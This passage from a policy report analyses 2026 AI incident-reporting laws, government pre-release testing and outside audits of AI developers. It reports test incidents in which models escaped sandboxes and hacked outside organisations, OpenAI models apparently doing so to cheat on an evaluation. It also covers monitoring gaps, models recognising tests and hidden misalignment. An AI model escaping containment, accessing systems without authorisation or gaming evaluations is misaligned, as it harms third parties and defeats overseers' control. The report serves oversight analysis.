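Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law omits outside audits and whistleblower protection and sets lower fines than the original proposal. It also uses a revenue test for large developers, as California does, instead of the earlier version's compute test.

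New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law most in how quickly developers must report and to whom. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that these developers will share the department's costs of running this system. California's law has no such levy.

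The EU AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the threshold in about three days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The EU AI Office can therefore learn about a large model before its training ends.

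The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each new model.

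| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | Providers of models above 10^25 operations or designated by the Commission |
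| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Notice before release | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Statement of identity and ownership | Notice within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

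For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

The state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, and federal bills could replace some of their provisions. If a federal incident-reporting standard is adopted, Cal OES can accept it in place of California's, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a similar power for New York's new office.

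### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had already disclosed on July 21 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

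Anthropic was the first of the other three to disclose incidents, reporting on July 30 that its models had entered three organisations' systems. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's September paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models about a week after Anthropic's first announcement. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this in September, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

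SB 53 probably did not require any of these companies to tell California. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The same reasoning almost certainly applies to the other three. Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The only other trigger was deception of the developer, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. New York's law was not yet in force, and its 72-hour deadline might not have applied anyway, because the law's final version uses some of California's key definitions.

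The European rules come closer, because the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly covers cyberattacks, so a model's intrusion into another company could qualify. But the Act governs models that developers place on the EU market, and it is less clear how it treats an unreleased model being tested in another country. Meta has not signed the code, so it has only the Act's vaguer duty to report "without undue delay". Google's incidents also happened before the Commission could enforce any of these duties.

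If a government had learned promptly of the first incident, in which a contractor's tests reached the real internet, it could have told the contractor's other clients that same day to check theirs. The contractor, a start-up called Irregular, ran the tests in both the Google and Meta cases, and its spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Each developer could see only its own case, and the contractor had no duty to report because, as CSIS notes, the California and New York laws place obligations only on developers. Irregular could still have reported voluntarily, because Cal OES accepts reports from the public.

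An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on June 18. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate data, but the episode shows that a government can depend on a foreign company to decide when to tell it about a breach of its own systems.

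### Redrawing the threshold

California reacted within months. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on September 18, described AI agents hacking other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and directed state officials to advise on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover such cases. Their November advice recommends more incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent checks and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

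A wider definition needs a clear limit, or Cal OES will receive more reports than it can use. OpenAI found that its agents had interacted with several federal websites in unexpected ways, but on the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites they had read only public information. Reading public pages is worth recording inside the company but hardly merits an emergency report. A workable rule would require developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system they don't own. This would have covered the Anthropic, Meta, Google and Hugging Face cases but not the reading of public pages, and nobody would have had to estimate the risk of catastrophe first.

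In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the handling of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also consider it unsettled which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. Under the law, as they describe it, companies are trusted to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims. After a year in which models found unknown software flaws and entered outside databases, they conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

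Cal OES will need people who can tell an odd but harmless log entry from an early sign of a serious problem. One of the Carnegie writers has since joined the office. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Companies write their own frameworks

SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their disclosures contain. According to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for them. Developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company must follow its framework once it is published, which gives the document legal force but also makes precise promises risky. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to test every model for a named weapons-related ability before staff may use it than a promise of "appropriate testing at suitable stages".

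In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft required large developers to hire an outside evaluator, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. A state official reading a framework therefore has little to compare it with except another company's framework, which may define the same danger differently.

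The EU code has stricter requirements for what reports contain, and its signatories send them to an office whose job is to read them. But the developer still chooses many of the tests and writes up the results, so the reports are useful for asking better questions but are not independent measurements. California's November proposal that the state set baseline standards would make reports easier to compare, if officials can update the standards as fast as the tests change.

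### Reports every quarter, models every month

Routine reports also arrive too slowly. At the latest pace METR has measured, time horizons nearly double between one quarterly summary and the next. If a developer starts using a new model internally on January 2, just after sending its summary for the previous quarter, Cal OES may not read about the model's risks until April. By then the developer may have released the model or used it to help build a successor.

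The European notice comes earlier but contains less detail. Developers notify the AI Office that a large model exists or soon will, but normally submit the detailed report around the time the model reaches the market. Neither system gives a government a detailed account of a model's abilities when the developer's staff begin to rely on it.

More frequent reports would help only a little. Monthly summaries would triple the paperwork, and many would probably repeat earlier ones. It would be better to tie some reports to events, such as the first internal use of a new model or a test result above a level named in the developer's framework. OpenAI made a related proposal a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, asking that the law require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents while they are still being trained and tested (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation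 from California*). This monitoring would catch some problems that companies now discover months later or never, but the government would learn of them only if the law also required companies to report what they found.

### What candour costs

The test incidents also show why companies hesitate to volunteer bad news. Anthropic came forward before Meta or Google and later disclosed a fourth case, so a count of incidents makes it look the worst of the three, even if it only searched harder or reported sooner. A company that never examines its old test logs will have nothing to disclose, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a company that had no incidents.

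Confidential reporting reduces this drawback because a developer can tell Cal OES without telling its customers. But the industry has only a handful of large developers, so readers of the annual summaries will often guess which company is meant. Anonymity also disadvantages the public, because reports without names don't help customers choose the more careful supplier.

A duty that applies to every developer deals with the problem more directly. If all of them must report the same kinds of event, filing a report no longer makes a developer look unusually careless, and staying silent becomes a legal risk. This may be one reason developers sometimes ask for rules they used to oppose. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 the year before it asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports another possible motive: large companies can absorb the costs of stricter security more easily than smaller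 rivals. A company could have both motives. Legislators can adopt the proposal and still limit the burden on small firms, as the revenue threshold already does.

### The case for light duties

Defenders of these laws think they work because they are modest. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar argument from a libertarian position. On this view, disclosure, unlike prescribed tests or approval before release, lets companies experiment and gives legislators evidence about which risks are real.

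Light duties are also much easier to pass into law. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, while the Commission first drafted the EU AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Newsom had vetoed a heavier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have mostly failed, while those closest to existing industry practice have become law. Compliance also takes little extra work, at least for the public reports, because a large developer that already publishes a framework and system cards has much of the material it needs.

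These duties have already been useful. A published framework lets the attorney general, researchers and journalists compare a company's conduct with its promises. Even the failure over Hugging Face showed legislators which definition to change, and California had a proposal ready four months after OpenAI's disclosure. A state with no law would first have had to argue over whether to require reports.

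The case for moving slowly is weaker for incident reports than for frameworks. It rests on uncertainty about which rules will prove useful, and after the summer of 2026 there is little doubt that incident reporting would be useful. Requiring a company to send a one-page notice when a model breaks into someone else's computer doesn't lock a testing method into law, and a company that has discovered such a break-in already has most of what it needs to write the notice. The benefits are also greater, since a prompt notice can prevent the next incident at another company.

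## Government testing of models before and after release

A developer's report is the company's own account of its model, so officials have to run the model themselves to check it. In the United States, no law requires a developer to hand over a model before release, so government testers work with whatever the company agrees to give them. UK AISI has no regulatory powers and also relies on companies' cooperation.

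Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with what is now CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Each company agreed to provide its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

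Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's site. The department gave no explanation, and the centre continued testing.

### Inside a test

A test starts when the developer gives the centre access to a model, often before its public release. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have given a useful answer. Without these refusals, testers can measure what the model would do for someone who had stolen its weights or bypassed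 its safeguards. They also need a version with the safeguards intact, to measure how hard those are to bypass.

Testers who get access to a model don't automatically get access to the company's documents. The Congressional Research Service expects developers that join the newer federal scheme to face more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they used and what they found when they tried to make it misbehave. The answers save testers a lot of time, because a team that knows which attacks the developer has tried can spend its few weeks on others.

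Staff from other agencies can join the work through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. It shares its findings with the developer, which can then fix problems, and with officials elsewhere in government. The public learns only what the centre or the developer chooses to publish.

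FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test from October 2026 that the company Scale AI built with the centre. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but that could also help someone with bad intentions. They cover subjects such as molecular design and compound synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

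Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. The researchers were more surprised by how the models handled risk. They expected models to refuse when the danger was high and the benefit low, and to answer when it was the other way round, but they found no such pattern. Models usually answered questions even after recognising them as potentially dangerous. A test of chemical knowledge alone would have missed this behaviour, which is the part developers can most readily address.

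Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. This makes the scores a more trustworthy measure of ability, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions. Scale and the centre took 20 months to produce their first benchmark after announcing their partnership in February 2025. The best models' time horizons doubled several times in that period.

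### Why classified knowledge helps

AI companies employ good chemists, biologists and security researchers, but few of them know in detail how real weapons programmes succeeded or failed. Published science covers much of what a weapon-maker would need but leaves out some of the practical steps that are hardest to get right. A model adds little danger when it repeats published science but a great deal when it supplies one of these missing steps, and only someone who already knows the step can tell the difference.

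An intelligence agency knows which kinds of software flaw its hackers rely on and which defences have stopped them, so it can judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended target or only against a practice network. Companies lack this knowledge when they write their own tests, and the agency can't share it without risking a leak. The agreements of May 2026 therefore allow for testing in classified settings. NIST's mandate for the centre is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate methods with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

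This secrecy makes it harder for developers to fix their models. If a company's staff lack security clearances, the company may learn that its model gave an unacceptable answer without learning which one.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order set up a second testing channel that uses classified knowledge. It directs a group of agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

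Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered model. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. The partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences, which means the public may wait more than 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

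The order left the details to a framework that agencies finished around the start of August. The White House showed it to invited companies but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so other companies, researchers and allied governments had to guess at its contents. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials didn't let the invited companies scan or photograph the final text, so they had to rely on memory. A month later, companies still didn't know who would review their models or exactly which models counted as frontier models. One source said the definition in effect relied on developers to recognize when they were making one.

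In September the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records about the AI testing framework. The White House cyber office still declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in the autumn in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access. Strict storage makes sense because a government system full of unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. But Fortune's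 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the limit on employees seems to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, a company that takes part could lose full use of its best model for up to a month, which gives it a good reason to submit the model as late as possible.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. Some of the companies that make them worry about losing customers to closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exclusion is also a problem for monitoring because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so only testing beforehand can prevent harm.

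### How voluntary the scheme is

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the word "voluntary" misleading because of what happened after the order, as Adam Conner describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8.

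OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request delayed a product by nearly two weeks. The evidence that OpenAI complied out of fear is weaker, though any company that had just watched a competitor lose its best products would think carefully before refusing. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a president deciding such cases in secret, without published standards or a way to challenge the decision in court.

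This kind of pressure probably gives government testers access to more models than a purely voluntary scheme would. But a developer that doesn't know which test results would delay its launch has a reason to show the government as little as possible, and its cooperation may end when the administration applying the pressure leaves office.

### The halt to published assessments

The week after Trump signed the order, news emerged that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre was to pause publication while the government put the order into effect, but would keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

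The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some administration officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI had called for strengthening the centre a week earlier. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

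Testers have a decent case for withholding some results. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a particular kind of system would help attackers, and the results of a classified test could reveal what American intelligence agencies can do. But testers can still publish their overall findings. Scale, for example, published the scores from DualChem but withheld the questions.

The halt also seems to have been incomplete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the reported instruction. Either the halt didn't apply to foreign models or someone made an exception. The American government has told the public something about the dangers of a Chinese model while withholding its findings on the American models that far more Americans use.

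Publishing federal test results would also help state officials. California's emergency office receives risk summaries that developers write about their own models, and it could compare those summaries with federal tests of the same models.

### British and American results compared

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the news site Transformer in July 2026, reports that the documents OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI. They list none found by CAISI, the American centre, which has less money and fewer staff.

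This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one kind of output. A company decides whom to credit in its own documents and may be unable to mention findings from a classified test. The American centre also spends time measuring capabilities and assessing foreign models, and this work does not add to a list of vulnerabilities in an American product.

The companies gave the US centre more credit a year earlier. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with finding two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and reported fixing them within one business day. OpenAI also credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said both teams had found ways around its protections. The US centre could clearly do this work in 2025. Its absence from the 2026 documents might mean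 that it now finds less, that it works more secretly, or that companies have less reason to mention it.

Transformer found a wider gap in influence between the American centre and UK AISI. The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but its evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. UK AISI's results have a more direct route to people who can act on them, because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other British agencies, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

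British testing still depends on American companies, and perhaps increasingly on the American government. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' sources didn't know whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If the US government did restrict sharing, UK AISI would lose access to the most important models before release, and American developers would no longer have the help of a team that has repeatedly found flaws in their products.

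### Following a trend through tests

Both countries' tests give a fairly good picture of a single model shortly before it is released. They are much less useful for tracking how AI development is changing, mainly because of their timing. In August, American officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This has a practical advantage, because developers keep adjusting a model until late in development, and results from an early version may not apply to the final one.

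It also means that testing starts late. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a 30-day review begins after its staff have already relied on the model for two months. A model that the company never releases wouldn't be reviewed at all, even if it was doing much of the company's research. The text of the order allows earlier testing, since developers may approach the government about models under development. A company could submit one version when its staff start using the model and another just before release, so that testers could see what had changed.

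Identifying a trend also requires an unbroken series of test results. Developers can decline to take part or stop later, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do. A company has the most reason to withhold the model most likely to cause it trouble, so the missing results wouldn't be a random sample. The remaining scores could show steady, reassuring progress because they leave out the worrying model.

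Even with full cooperation, small changes in capability are hard to detect. If we treat DualChem's 600 questions as a random sample of the chemistry that matters, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A new model that scored 52 percent might therefore be no better than an old one that scored 50. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing answers question by question or by adding questions, but they have to keep enough of the original test to make the comparison fair. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

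### A second opinion for the NSA

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes two changes to the order. It starts from the role of the NSA director, who both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a particular model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

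Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

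Conner's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. An electricity company that failed to get early access could then see which requirement it had not met. Conner also wants such rules for a more political reason, since an administration could at present secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's.

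The research centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the Pentagon, which pays them and includes the NSA. They could probably catch a badly designed test or a threshold set too high or too low. It is less clear that they would resist a decision the Pentagon had already made for political reasons. Adding an assessor also takes time, though Liu considers this manageable because the centres are already under contract. But a second team would have to share a window of at most 30 days unless it did most of its checking on the test itself before any model arrived.

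Liu wanted to keep the order's original goals, so her plan leaves participation voluntary and the benchmarks classified. It would make the NSA's judgement of a given model more reliable, but it would not bring in developers that choose not to participate or give testers earlier access. Earlier access may be easier to achieve than wider participation, because the order already allows early contact and officials would only have to stop asking companies to wait.

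## Outside auditors and inspectors inside AI companies

Officials can test a model to learn what it can do, but it takes an audit to find out who at the company could copy its weights, what staff let it do on internal systems, and whether anybody reads the alerts when it misbehaves. An auditor usually starts from a claim the company has made, such as that a certain risk is low. The auditor then asks for the security settings, usage logs, monitoring records and notes of release decisions behind the claim, and judges whether they support it.

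In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. The faults in the survey also matter for any later report that relies on a staff survey.

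Preparing for an audit can also uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found its fourth hacking incident. Its first search used an AI agent to review about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, but missed a batch. Staff came across that batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a break-in from January in it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

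### What each level of access can establish

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets it see. In about a year, METR has examined Anthropic's claims with several levels of access, which makes those levels unusually easy to compare.

| The auditor has | It can establish | It can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the company's argument follows from the facts it gives | That the facts are wrong, or that the company left out awkward ones |
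| The company's internal report | Whether the public version omits anything important | That the internal report is itself mistaken or incomplete |
| Supporting documents, written answers and interviews | Whether records and staff back up particular statements | That there is a problem it never asked about |
| Employee-like access to internal systems | Whether practice matches the documents | That its own methods miss the same danger the company missed |

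For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In a similar review of Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This access is enough for an auditor to investigate a doubtful statement, but only if the auditor notices it.

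Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work in the company's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

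Trade secrets become a bigger problem as access deepens, because more of what the auditor knows is confidential. Anthropic says outsiders should see the sensitive material, then publish their reasoning and as much evidence as they can. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic tested this approach. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but can't evaluate it themselves.

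Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. When a redaction does matter, a government could hold the full report. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes that developers file unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator and that someone be assigned to rule on disputed redactions.

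### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is the risk that a model doing important work pursues aims its developer never intended, with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" previously, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

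Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. According to the report, the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Undetected severe misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely, and the expected harm from undetected severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low. Two claims concern how likely monitoring and other barriers are to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned. The report also claims that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of anyone deliberately making a model misaligned.

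Much depends on the claim that severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment is very unlikely, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its barriers would prevent a catastrophe from a model that had it. Anthropic gives four arguments for the claim, based on earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and alignment tests. How strong the arguments are together depends on how independent they are. If each one alone cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent arguments would cut them by a factor of 81, but four that shared a mistaken assumption might do little better than one. One such assumption would be that models behave the same way in tests as they do at work. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

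Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR took on the review before it received employee-like access, and the older terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication or cut any part. Anthropic cut nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

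Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This kind of reassurance doesn't last long, because every developer is working to remove the limits it depends on. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. Applying the July rating to December's models would mean relying on those limits, the part of the argument most likely to have changed.

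The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold the examples, because a list of gaps in a monitoring system would help people evade it. But the public version could have given readers too favourable an impression even if every sentence in it was accurate.

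One lightweight review of one company can't show how misleading public risk reports are in general, but it does suggest that redaction tends to make safeguards look better than they are. Security is an especially good reason to remove details of weaknesses. An official who has only the public report should probably trust its account of what a model can do, which others can test, more than its account of how well the company monitors the model.

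Even with better access, auditors would have faced other problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on that test.

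Cotra's point is hard to dispute when the question is whether a model is safe, but auditors can settle smaller questions with existing methods. They can check whether monitoring software was running, how long alerts went unread, and whether a promised test took place before staff got the model. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content), which led the company to raise its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who checked every month that the filters covered what they should would have had a good chance of finding the gap within weeks.

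### The 31 December deadline

Until this autumn, AI developers arranged outside audits only if they wanted them. On September 29, six companies publicly promised to have them by signing a voluntary pact with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the other three. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to federal testing in May, did not sign. Trump called the pact morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

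The pact had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

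An auditor that starts work on January 1 may spend its first month with no agreed standards to audit against, and the directors may meet before it has anything to report. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

Anthropic already works with several evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The other signatories may have trouble finding equally qualified people. If each of the six companies wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Few people meet both conditions, because the obvious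 place to gain that expertise is an AI company that pays its staff partly in shares.

Critics doubt that even METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR's staff too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

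METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that friendships haven't softened its judgement, and METR could hire more people. But it can't resolve the last objection itself, because Anthropic gave it access voluntarily and could end the arrangement after a damaging report. To have secure access, an auditor needs a law or a contract that the company can't cancel.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

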